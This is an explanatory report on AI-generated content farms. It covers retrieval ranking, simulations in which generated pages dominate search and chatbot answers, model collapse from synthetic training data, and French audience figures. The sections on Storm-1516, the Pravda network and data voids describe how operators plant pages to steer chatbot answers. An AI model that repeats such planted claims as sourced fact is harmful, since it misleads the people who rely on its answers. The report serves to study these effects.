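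Generated errors can also enter Wikipedia without a content farm. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes paid contributors whose AI translations added unsourced sentences, swapped sources and based whole paragraphs on unrelated material. Wikipedia's editors restricted several of these contributors. If a content farm rewrote one of the articles before an editor corrected it, and another Wikipedia article then cited the farm's version, the invented sentence would have a source. No one seems to have traced a claim through this loop, which would be hard because farms rarely name their sources.

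## Search engines and chatbots that draw on generated pages

Chatbots that search the web usually name their sources, so researchers can check how many of the cited pages are machine-written. Researchers have also simulated searches where generated pages fill the pool being searched, and generated text soon dominates the results. In most counts of what search engines and chatbots cite today, its share is much smaller.

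### From question to answer

Before anyone searches, a search engine's crawler collects pages and builds an index, which lists the pages that contain each word. Content farms benefit from publishing in bulk because it can put more of their pages in the index, but they lose this advantage if the search company drops those pages, as Google did with most of National Today's.

When a question arrives, a fast program picks some candidates from millions of pages. The older method compares words. Its best-known formula, BM25, gives a page points for every word of the question that it contains, and rare words earn more. In simplified form:

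points for a word = ln(pages in the index ÷ pages containing the word)

Suppose an index holds a million pages, of which 200,000 contain "week", 1,000 contain "taco" and 500 contain "Humboldt". In a search for "Humboldt taco week", "week" is worth about 1.6 points, "taco" 6.9 and "Humboldt" 7.6. BM25 also gives less credit for each repetition and adjusts for the length of the page. A local paper's article on Taco Week and a farm's rewrite of it would both contain all three words, so the score can't be used to identify the original.

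The newer method compares meanings. A model turns the question and each page into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things, and the program returns the pages whose lists are closest to the question's. A search for "taco festival" can find an article that never uses the word "festival". Generated text tends to rank well in these searches, partly because it keeps closely to its subject.

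Many systems then re-rank the candidates using a slower model that reads the question together with each page and puts the best matches first. Search engines can also consider links and reputation, which count against a new farm.

In the last step of retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives the question and the top passages, often about ten, and writes an answer with citations. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* suggests that Google's AI Overviews often cite pages from beyond the first page of results because the system runs extra "fan-out" searches on related questions. A page can therefore be cited in an answer without ranking well for the question itself.

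### An early simulation

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, started with a collection of human-written text and 200 questions from each of four standard question sets. For each question, they added five texts written by language models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and looked at the top five search results. With BM25, a keyword-based ranker, generated texts took between 20% and 58% of these places, depending on the question set. With a strong meaning-based ranker, they took 81% to 86%. Re-ranking BM25's results with a model raised the generated share to between 47% and 83%.

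The researchers then had the models answer from the search results, added the new answers to the collection, and repeated this for ten rounds. By the end, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. If each of the five models added one text per question in every round, each question had about 50 generated texts by then, enough to fill the top 50.

The search results became about a fifth less likely to contain the right answer, but the models still answered as many questions correctly as before. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top results contained the right answer for questions a model got right, and almost none did for questions it got wrong. Accurate human-written pages on the questions it got wrong had dropped in the rankings, so the errors persisted.

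This setup favoured generated text, because the models had written each text to answer the exact question the researchers then searched for. No one published new human-written pages during the ten rounds, either.

### Polished articles and false ones

Yu, Kim and Kim, researchers at the South Korean search company NAVER, imitated content farms more closely in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026). They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages from Google for each. They then had GPT-5 nano, a cheap model of the kind a farm would use, write two sets of 20 articles per question.

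The polished articles combined a random selection of the Google pages. The researchers told the model to act as a search specialist and work in rare keywords from those pages. For the false articles, the model wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the Google pages and then replaced names and figures with plausible wrong ones.

The researchers added the articles to the ten Google pages one at a time, so the generated share of the pool rose from zero to two thirds. At each stage they selected the top ten pages, ranking them once with BM25 and once with a language model. GPT-5 nano wrote answers from those pages, and the larger GPT-5 mini graded them.

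| Articles added per question | Generated share of pool | Generated share of top ten, BM25 | Same, model ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Same, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 polished | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 polished | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 polished | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 5 false | 33% | 14.0% | 0.02% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
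| 10 false | 50% | 24.3% | 0.01% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| 20 false | 67% | 19.0% | 0.09% | 65.6% | 67.9% |

Picking ten pages at random from the final pool would give 67% on average, only 13 points below the 80%. The rankers' preference for polished articles therefore added a little more than one place in the top ten.

Accuracy held up because GPT-5 mini found the right answer in 67% of the polished articles but only 52% of the Google pages, presumably since an article that combines several pages has more chances to include it. But the results became less varied. Eight of the ten were now rewrites of the same few pages, and a reader or a chatbot could easily mistake them for eight independent sources that agree.

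BM25 ranked the false articles lower than expected by chance, probably because the model had written them without the original pages or their keywords. Even so, false articles made up 24% of the top ten halfway through and about 19% at the end. The answering model cited almost none of them. Correct answers fell by 2.6 points with BM25, the largest drop in the table at the final stage, although with 1,000 questions a change of a point or two could be due to chance.

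The model ranker kept out nearly all the false articles, but it probably wasn't checking facts. GPT-5 mini classified 38% of these articles as containing the right answer, and the ranker excluded those too. It may have ranked them low because they had a clickbait style or only loosely fitted the question. A polished article with one altered figure might get past it, but the researchers did not test this.

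Yu and colleagues consider it too expensive for a large search engine to use a language model to rank the results of every search. At GPT-6 Luna's price, having the model read 30 articles of 1,000 words each would cost about 0.4 cents, roughly twice what a content farm earns from showing one advertisement.

### Models that read their own articles

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best Twitch streamers are, giving it the same web pages each time, and got ten different lists. Kai Cenat was on all of them and Squeezie on two. The researchers then turned one of the model's answers into an online article, replaced one of the pages with it and asked again. After five rounds of this, every streamer was on either all ten lists or none. Ninja, whom the model had mentioned often, had disappeared, while xQc had risen from half of the lists to all of them. When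 the researchers repeated the whole run, different streamers remained on the lists.

Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing agency Graphite, ran 1,528 such simulations on 1,019 questions. In one version, they replaced every page with the model's own articles in each round, and in another they replaced one page at a time. In the most realistic version, they added the articles to a pool containing the original pages and let a search program choose the passages.

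A set of answers counted as collapsed when all ten were essentially the same. For comparison questions, such as the one about streamers, all ten had to name exactly the same people or things. For general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, GPT-5.2 compared ten of the 45 possible pairs of answers and had to judge the two answers in every pair to be paraphrases of each other. The table gives the share of questions that met this test before and after the simulation.

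| Model | How its articles entered | Comparison questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Replaced all pages | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Replaced one page per round | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | Joined a searchable pool | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | Joined a searchable pool | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Replaced one page per round | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
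| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Replaced one page per round | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |

Overall, 79.6% of the simulations ended in collapse. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers varied as usual.

After GPT-5.2 Chat had received a single article of its own, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when it had written all the pages. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Its articles were also better organised and answered more directly, but even among pages with top marks for organisation, directness and relevance, it cited its own almost three times as often as the others.

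The cause could be style or content. Each article expanded on an answer that the model had just given to the same question, so the model may have favoured the article because its content matched that answer. Druck and Smith say their experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also didn't test whether a model favours articles written by a different model, which matters because a farm may well use a different model from the chatbot that later finds its pages.

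The simulations measure variety rather than truth, and the researchers left out factual questions because those should have a single answer. The simulations also included no one else publishing new pages. The presence of machine-written pages alone did not seem to cause the collapse, since about 40% of the original pages for the comparison questions were already machine-written and hardly any of those questions started out collapsed.

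### What search engines and chatbots cite now

In 2025 Graphite found that 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were AI-generated. The AI-generated articles tended to rank lower than human-written ones. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the detector Graphite used to count new articles wrongly flagged 4.2% of human texts and missed 0.6% of AI texts. If Graphite used the same detector here, correcting for those errors lowers the figures to about 10% and 14%.

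Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of these, and Pangram's detector classed 16% of those as AI-generated.

The true share is probably higher, because Pangram missed 31% of the 105 articles the researchers tested from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages cited, and wrongly flagged no others, the share would be 16% ÷ 0.69, or about 23%.

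Generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's citations, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. These shares are probably a little low because the totals include pages that the researchers could not read. Among subjects, politics had the smallest share of generated pages, at 11%.

Most of these pages probably didn't come from content farms. They included posts on Reddit, papers in the US government's medical archive and articles in the Times of India. Two thirds of the websites with a generated page had only one in the sample.

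Druck and Smith found much higher figures for ChatGPT. In January 2026, 38.9% of the pages it cited for their questions were machine-written, and in June 42.7% were. These figures include pages that mix human and AI text, which raises the total. Most of the questions asked for the best product, business or place, and marketers compete to appear in those answers. For general questions, the June figure was 27.5%.

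Different definitions of AI-generated content may explain even larger differences. Ong (2025), in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, ran links from a million AI Overviews through a detector made by Ahrefs. Ahrefs' high estimate for new pages suggests that the detector also counts many pages that a person wrote and then polished with a model.

Outside the "best product" questions, chatbots seem to cite machine-written pages no more often than would be expected from how common those pages are on the web. About a third of English pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with a corrected 23% of the pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, when a third of the pool was generated, 43% to 45% of the results were generated. The comparison is rough, because the web figure includes pages that a person wrote and AI edited.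 But signals such as links, which the simulations left out, probably keep many generated pages out of the results.

Google's AI Overviews may favour generated pages. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in searches on subjects such as health and money, the Overviews cited generated pages more often than human-written ones even when both ranked equally high. Most of the difference came from cited pages that did not appear in the search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026), which covered 55,393 trending searches, also found that nearly 30% of the cited domains were missing from the first page of results. Yet the cited domains were more credible overall than those on the first page. The Overviews could favour both generated pages and credible domains, since credible sites also publish AI text.

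### Storm-1516

Some operators publish specifically for chatbots and search engines. Of the 3,006 content farms on NewsGuard's March 2026 list, 358 (about 12%) belong to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) collects the evidence on who runs it. Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm". The US Treasury has sanctioned a Moscow organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election, and the French agency VIGINUM thinks the center may produce Storm-1516's material.

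The operation added more than 200 sites in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes*. It generates their articles by running versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own computers, so no AI company can close its account. Maitland and Lee (2025) found in *400 and Counting* that Russian influence operations, chiefly Storm-1516, overtook official state media in 2025 as the largest source of false claims about the war in Ukraine.

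Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots cite the 358 sites. The closest evidence is a 2024 audit in which NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by the 167-site network run by John Mark Dougan, an American former police officer. About a third of the answers repeated the false story, and most of the others debunked it. Because every question was about one of these stories, the audit can't show how often ordinary users would encounter them in chatbot answers.

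### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is better studied. Its roughly 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

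In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticised this audit for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a site in the Pravda network. All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to ten narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The other three questions were about widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to them cited the network.

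Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. Under BM25, a void helps a propagandist because rare terms score higher. In the million-page index, an invented name that appears on only three pages is worth 12.7 points, far more than "Humboldt", and all three pages belong to the people who invented it. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, cites the repetition of specific terms across fringe sites as one way disinformation exploits voids.

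The researchers take their result as evidence against deliberate manipulation, which goes a little too far. If the network had changed what the models learned in training, its claims should also have appeared in answers to broad questions, and they did not. But as the researchers acknowledge, an operator can create a void by inventing an event that no real newsroom will cover. The chatbot then finds the false page that the operator planted.

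The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Of 128 answers from each model, 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. "Contested" is a broad category, and two models are a small sample.

Сизов reports a larger study by the British think tank Demos, which asked five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a front created by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. Of the 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them. Mistral's model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation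 as its source.

In December 2026, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* described an automated system built to test chatbots on a larger scale. The chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. This held for questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and even more so for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

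| Test | Questions about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | The Pravda network's false claims | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 Kremlin-linked claims, mostly obscure | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by a sanctioned Russian front | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 70% to 71% |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 1% of people's questions about the war fall into a data void, and chatbots repeat false claims in 70% of their answers to those questions and 1% of their answers to the rest. The overall rate would be about 1.7%, but a test made up only of data-void questions would give a rate of 70%.

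Russian planners seem to have seen the value of such gaps. Сизов summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe plans for imitation news outlets, think tanks and reference sites in the style of Wikipedia, meant to influence search results and chatbots. The plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages, with hundreds of edits a month. For Armenia, the agency planned a reference site with misleading entries on local politicians, including the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. At least three such sites went online before the hosting company blocked them.

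## Training new models on generated text

Articles from content farms can also end up in the training data for new models. Rewriting and retrieval do not change the model, so a chatbot that repeats a farm's error today may give the right answer tomorrow if its search finds a better page. Training changes the model's internal numbers, and an error it picks up this way usually stays until the developers train it again. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a fixed model that repeatedly changes a text from a model that changes when it is trained on the text.

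Visokay and colleagues describe the public web as the largest source of training text for language models, and about a quarter of its pages now contain AI-generated text. Repeated training on such text can lead to model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy.

### A bell curve that learns from itself

A bell curve can serve as a simple substitute for the language model because two numbers describe it completely, its centre and its variance, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose adults in a town have an average height of 170 cm and 1 in 44 is taller than 190 cm. The first model is a bell curve fitted to the heights of 100 of these adults. Drawing 100 new heights at random from that curve corresponds to generating text. The second model is fitted only to those 100 new heights, the third only to heights drawn from the second, and so on.

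On average, each model slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures how far the heights lie from the average of its own sample, and they are on the whole closer to that average than to the true one. With 100 heights in each sample, the expected variance falls by 1% each generation. After 100 generations, 0.99^100, or about 37%, is left. In a curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance, only about 1 person in 2,100 is taller than 190 cm.

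Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance. However, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the curve still collapses. The random errors multiply from one generation to the next, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value. The curve therefore narrows in most chains of models, although a few chains with very wide curves keep the average variance constant.

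The result is very different if nobody throws the old data away. The second model then learns from 200 heights, the third from 300, and each new batch matters less. The expected loss is 1% in the first generation, 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out where this ends for n samples per generation:

share of variance left = sin(π/√n) ÷ (π/√n)

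For n = 100 this is 98.4%.

| Generation | Variance left if only the newest data are used | If all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Larger samples also help. If each generation discards the old data but draws twice as many samples as the one before, about 98% of the variance remains in the long run. Xu, He and Cheng proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) that the sample size has to keep growing to prevent collapse in such a loop. Real training sets have grown quickly, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

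### Why rare facts go first

Suppose a model trains on 100,000 news articles and then writes 100,000 new ones, choosing the event for each at random, in proportion to how often the originals covered it. An election that appeared in 5,000 of the originals will appear in about 5,000 of the new articles. A council vote that appeared in one original will appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, a model that trains only on the new articles can't learn about the vote.

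The table shows how often an event would disappear if every later model learned only from the previous one's articles.

| Original articles about the event | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 2 | 14% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | almost never | almost never |

A larger training set does not help if it still contains only one article about the council vote. With a million articles in each generation, the chance that the vote disappears in the first generation is still 37%. Real models probably do worse, because they tend to choose likely words and so write about unusual things less often than people do.

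### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each passage of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which made up a dataset as large as the original. They did this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

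"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" tested a series of language models, each trained on text generated by the one before. It measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and those trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about who designed English parish churches, the first model produced a muddled passage on church architecture. The next generation mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, the fifth listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

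The models repeated themselves a lot, so the researchers also tried penalising repetition. This made the results worse, with perplexity about double the original.

Another version of the experiment included a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. The dramatic result therefore comes from a loop with no human text after the first round. The experiment also used a very small model and generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, a method that probably speeds up the loss of unusual text.

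### Keeping the original data

In the main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that human text remains available after a model is trained, so generated text adds to it instead of replacing it.

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. The table gives the loss, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the original kind of story.

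| Model | First model | Fourth, data replaced | Fourth, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation, the smallest model's loss had reached 2.91 with replacement. Models that kept all the data also had more stories to learn from, which could explain their advantage, so the researchers gave the smallest replacement model an equally large set of purely generated stories. By the fourth generation its loss was 2.18, lower than 2.39 but still higher than at the start.

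Sampling temperature strongly affected the loss. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, the smallest model's loss reached 9.85 after ten generations of replacement. A low temperature helps preserve facts through a chain of rewrites, but in a training loop it removes less likely wording that should be in the next model's training data.

The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If C is the error of the first model, the error of the nth is:

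- data replaced: C × n
- data kept: C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.64 × C

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if the data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they are kept.

Children's stories are a poor stand-in for news because they contain no facts about real events that could be lost, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original collection. An experiment with photographs of faces is closer to the problem of rare facts. When all the earlier data stayed in the training set, the image model still produced varied faces, but details such as glasses became less common, and its error rose slowly from one generation to the next.

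Developers may also be unable to train on everything. Kazdan and colleagues kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. Performance fell faster than when models trained on the full collection, but more slowly than when new text replaced the old, and it usually levelled off. The setup is riskier for a single local article than these results suggest, because once nine generations of text have joined the original, the article has only a 10% chance of being in the next model's sample.

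Six researchers co-wrote both replies, so the papers are not independent evidence. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that another group proved a similar result for the variance.

### The dispute over small amounts

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, showing that in a regression setting even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. A simple average helps show why. Suppose 99% of the pages that give a town's population contain random errors, and the other 1% are generated pages that all give a figure 10% too high. As the number of pages grows, the random errors cancel out, but the average stays 0.1% too high.

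An error of 0.1% would matter little in practice, so whether it counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that keeping earlier data avoids collapse.

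Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions. They calculate that, in a simple model of the replacement loop, developers could train trillions of models on the available text before noticing the onset of total collapse, when only one kind of output is left. But the council vote can disappear in the first generation. The researchers expect models to lose some rare data, although they don't know how much or how fast.

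### Deliberate use

Developers also generate training text on purpose. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to three billion parameters, on different mixtures of web pages and generated text. Some of the generated text was web pages that a model had rephrased in a clear style like Wikipedia's, and the rest was new "textbooks" that a model wrote from outlines.

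Models trained on large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster with a mix of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web pages than with web pages alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Rephrased text alone was no better than web pages, and textbooks alone were clearly worse.

This result does not show that farm articles are good training data. Meta's researchers knew which pages were generated and could limit their share, but farm articles are not labelled. The study covered only one generation and measured how well models predicted words, so a model could score well and still learn errors, such as the claim that Juana Hernandez attended Taco Week. Kang and colleagues warn that large-scale use of generated text could embed misinformation in models.

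### Filtering

To reduce the generated text in their training data, developers can run an AI detector over the pages they collect. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) adapts the equations for the spread of infections to describe how models and training data contaminate each other. In these equations, better detection affected the outcome more than any other factor, although Wang's estimates for the real web are only illustrative.

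Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages contain AI text, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the human pages. It removes 228 AI pages and about 15 human ones. AI text then makes up 1.6% of what is left, which is still more than the 1% in Dohmatob and colleagues' result. If the detector catches only 36% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, AI text makes up 17%. Filtering may therefore work much better for English pages than for pages in other languages.

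A strict filter can also remove too much. *SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) describes a tool that estimates how much of a collection is synthetic from its vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability. In a small test, Myakala and Namburi found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data, so they could not show that filtering helped. They also found that removing more text than was synthetic could do harm.

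Many AI-written newspaper articles contain real reporting, so a filter that removes generated text from training data could also remove local news. For example, if a reporter had a model turn her notes on a council meeting into an article, the filter could remove the only record of the vote.

### Local events

Models have improved while AI text has spread across the web. In the document-editing test by Laban and colleagues, for example, newer models kept far more of a document correct than GPT 4o did. This is good evidence against general collapse at present levels of contamination. It doesn't rule out some damage, because developers also used more computing power and better training methods, and the models might have been even better without the generated text.

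General scores are also a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts. If five of a test's 10,000 questions are about small-town councils, a model that forgets everything about the councils loses at most 0.05 percentage points. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found a similar problem with social bias, which could increase in models trained repeatedly on synthetic data before there were strong signs of collapse.

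None of these experiments tested whether models retained facts about particular local events. The web data give some reason for concern, because AI text has grown fastest on the least connected sites, which include those of small businesses and local organisations.

Models may also learn a false version of an event. If a farm network publishes ten rewrites of one local article and each repeats the same invented quotation, the training data contain the quotation ten times and the accurate article once. Developers usually remove near-identical pages before training, but Metales and colleagues found that software that compares wording can miss rewrites.

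Keeping the original data protects a fact only if an accurate original exists. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already have large collections of text from when the internet was still mostly human-written. Those collections can preserve what newspapers reported before 2022. The earliest article about a council vote in 2026 may already be machine-written, and in a town without a newspaper it may be the only one.

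## Who reads these sites and what newsrooms lose

Where a town still has a newspaper, residents can read a reporter's account of a council vote instead of a farm's copy. The best figures on how many people read the copies come from France. The first appeared in *Un quart des Français consultent des sites générés par l'IA* (2025), from GESTE, an association of French online publishers. GESTE worked with Next and Médiamétrie, the company that measures French television and internet audiences. The publishers compete with the farms and have an interest in a high figure, but Médiamétrie measured the audience.

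### A quarter of the French

Médiamétrie used a panel of about 20,000 people aged two and over, whose computers, phones and tablets automatically recorded the sites they visited. It could measure visits to 231 of the 251 sites on Next's list that had been among Discover's 1,000 most recommended. Panel members visited 186 of those 231 between January and October 2025.

In October 2025, 15.7 million people in France, or 24.5% of the population, visited at least one of the sites, according to Krug and Manach. A single site with that many visitors would have been the country's eighth largest news site.

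The visitors were older than the readers of ordinary news sites. In that month, 37.5% of people aged 50 to 64 and 36.7% of those over 65 opened at least one AI news site, compared with 9.2% of people aged 15 to 24. On an average day, 43% of the visitors were 65 or older, compared with 35% for ordinary news sites and 23% of the whole population. Visitors also spent about 15% more time online than other people their age.

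The 77% of visits that came just after a visit to Google may not all have started with a click there, because Médiamétrie recorded only which site a person had open immediately before. Someone who looked up an address on Google and then opened a bookmark would also count. The researchers also chose sites that Discover had recommended, which makes a high share for Google more likely, and sites that depend on Facebook or on selling links would give a different figure.

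### One per cent of the attention

The same measurement shows how little time people spent on the sites.

| Average day, October 2025 | AI news sites | News sites |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,732,000 | 17,252,000 |
| Time per visitor | 1 min 15 s | 11 min 14 s |
| Pages per visitor | 3 | 10 |
| Time per page | 25 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Pages viewed in total | 4.4 million | 170.8 million |

Multiplying visitors by time gives the total attention for each group:

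(1,732,000 × 75 seconds) ÷ (17,252,000 × 674 seconds) = 1.1%

The AI sites had a tenth as many daily visitors as news sites, and each visitor stayed a ninth as long. People spent about 36,000 hours a day on all the AI sites together, compared with 3.2 million on news sites.

The monthly figure counts everyone who visited at least once, so it can reach a quarter of the population even though the sites receive very little attention. Someone who opened one page for ten seconds counts as much as someone who came every day. The sites had 1.73 million visitors a day and 15.7 million in the month, so the average visitor came on three to four days and spent a little over four minutes on them in all of October.

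The newspaper 20 Minutes also had 15.7 million monthly visitors in January 2026, and each spent about 20 minutes there over the month, according to *Résultats audiences digitales 3 écrans* (2026), a report from the advertising sales company 366. Visitors to some real newspapers stay only briefly, though. They spent 79 seconds a day on the local news site Actu.fr and 99 on Le Parisien. The 11 minutes in the table is much longer partly because it adds up the time a person spends on all news sites in a day.

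The audience seems to have grown since. GESTE reported 23 million monthly visitors in April 2026, and 3.5 million over an unstated shorter period, presumably a day. However, Médiamétrie had changed its method in January and advised against publishing trends across the change. Its *Total Internet Audience in France in January 2026* describes a new panel of nearly 10,000 people aged 11 and over, half the size of the old one. The list of sites also now included some that Microsoft's MSN recommended. If 3.5 million people a day each still spent 75 seconds on the sites, the total would be about 2% of the time people spent on news sites in October.

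### Why the real audience is larger

Médiamétrie measured fewer than 3% of the 8,900 sites that Next had listed by then, so the 15.7 million is a lower bound. The other sites were probably much smaller, since Discover had not recommended them often, but some of their readers would not have visited any of the 186.

The count also leaves out people who saw a farm's claim without visiting the farm. Discover shows a headline and picture to everyone who scrolls past, so a person can read that banknotes are about to disappear without opening the article. Others see the claims in Wikipedia, where volunteers found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of the roughly 20,000 sites now on Next's list, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026).

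The figure may be too high. The study included sites whose content was "wholly or partly" AI-generated, so some visitors may have read only articles that people wrote.

### Copied stories

KTRE, a television station in East Texas, reported on a local mother whose ten-year-old daughter had died of a rare brain tumour. National Today published a rewritten copy without credit. Mellie Valencia, who reported the story for KTRE, told Harrison Dupré that she had put a lot of work into it and got to know the family. Robert Cox, who covers New Rochelle in New York for the local site Talk of the Sound, spent a week on a crime story and then found a copy of it that added no new facts.

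A newsroom earns most from a story while no one else has it, and copying programs can cut that time to almost nothing. National Today rewrote one of Futurism's interviews on the evening it came out. The southern French newspaper Var-Matin says a site called Varactu turned the paper's exclusives into short items within minutes. Varactu denies plagiarism and says it uses AI only for formatting. Lafon and colleagues report that in May 2026 the commission that recognises French press titles refused to renew Varactu's status, partly because it concluded that AI was writing the articles.

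The copies then compete with the originals for the same readers. Harrison Dupré found National Today's articles alongside local reporting in Google Search and Google News. 404 Media found that Google News also carried articles from a site that had copied a Heavy.com story, including a picture with Heavy.com's watermark. In Discover, every article from a farm takes a place that a newsroom's article could have had. The nine large French sites that Google removed in November 2026 had supplied about 2% of all the articles Discover showed in France, according to Le Fil IA.

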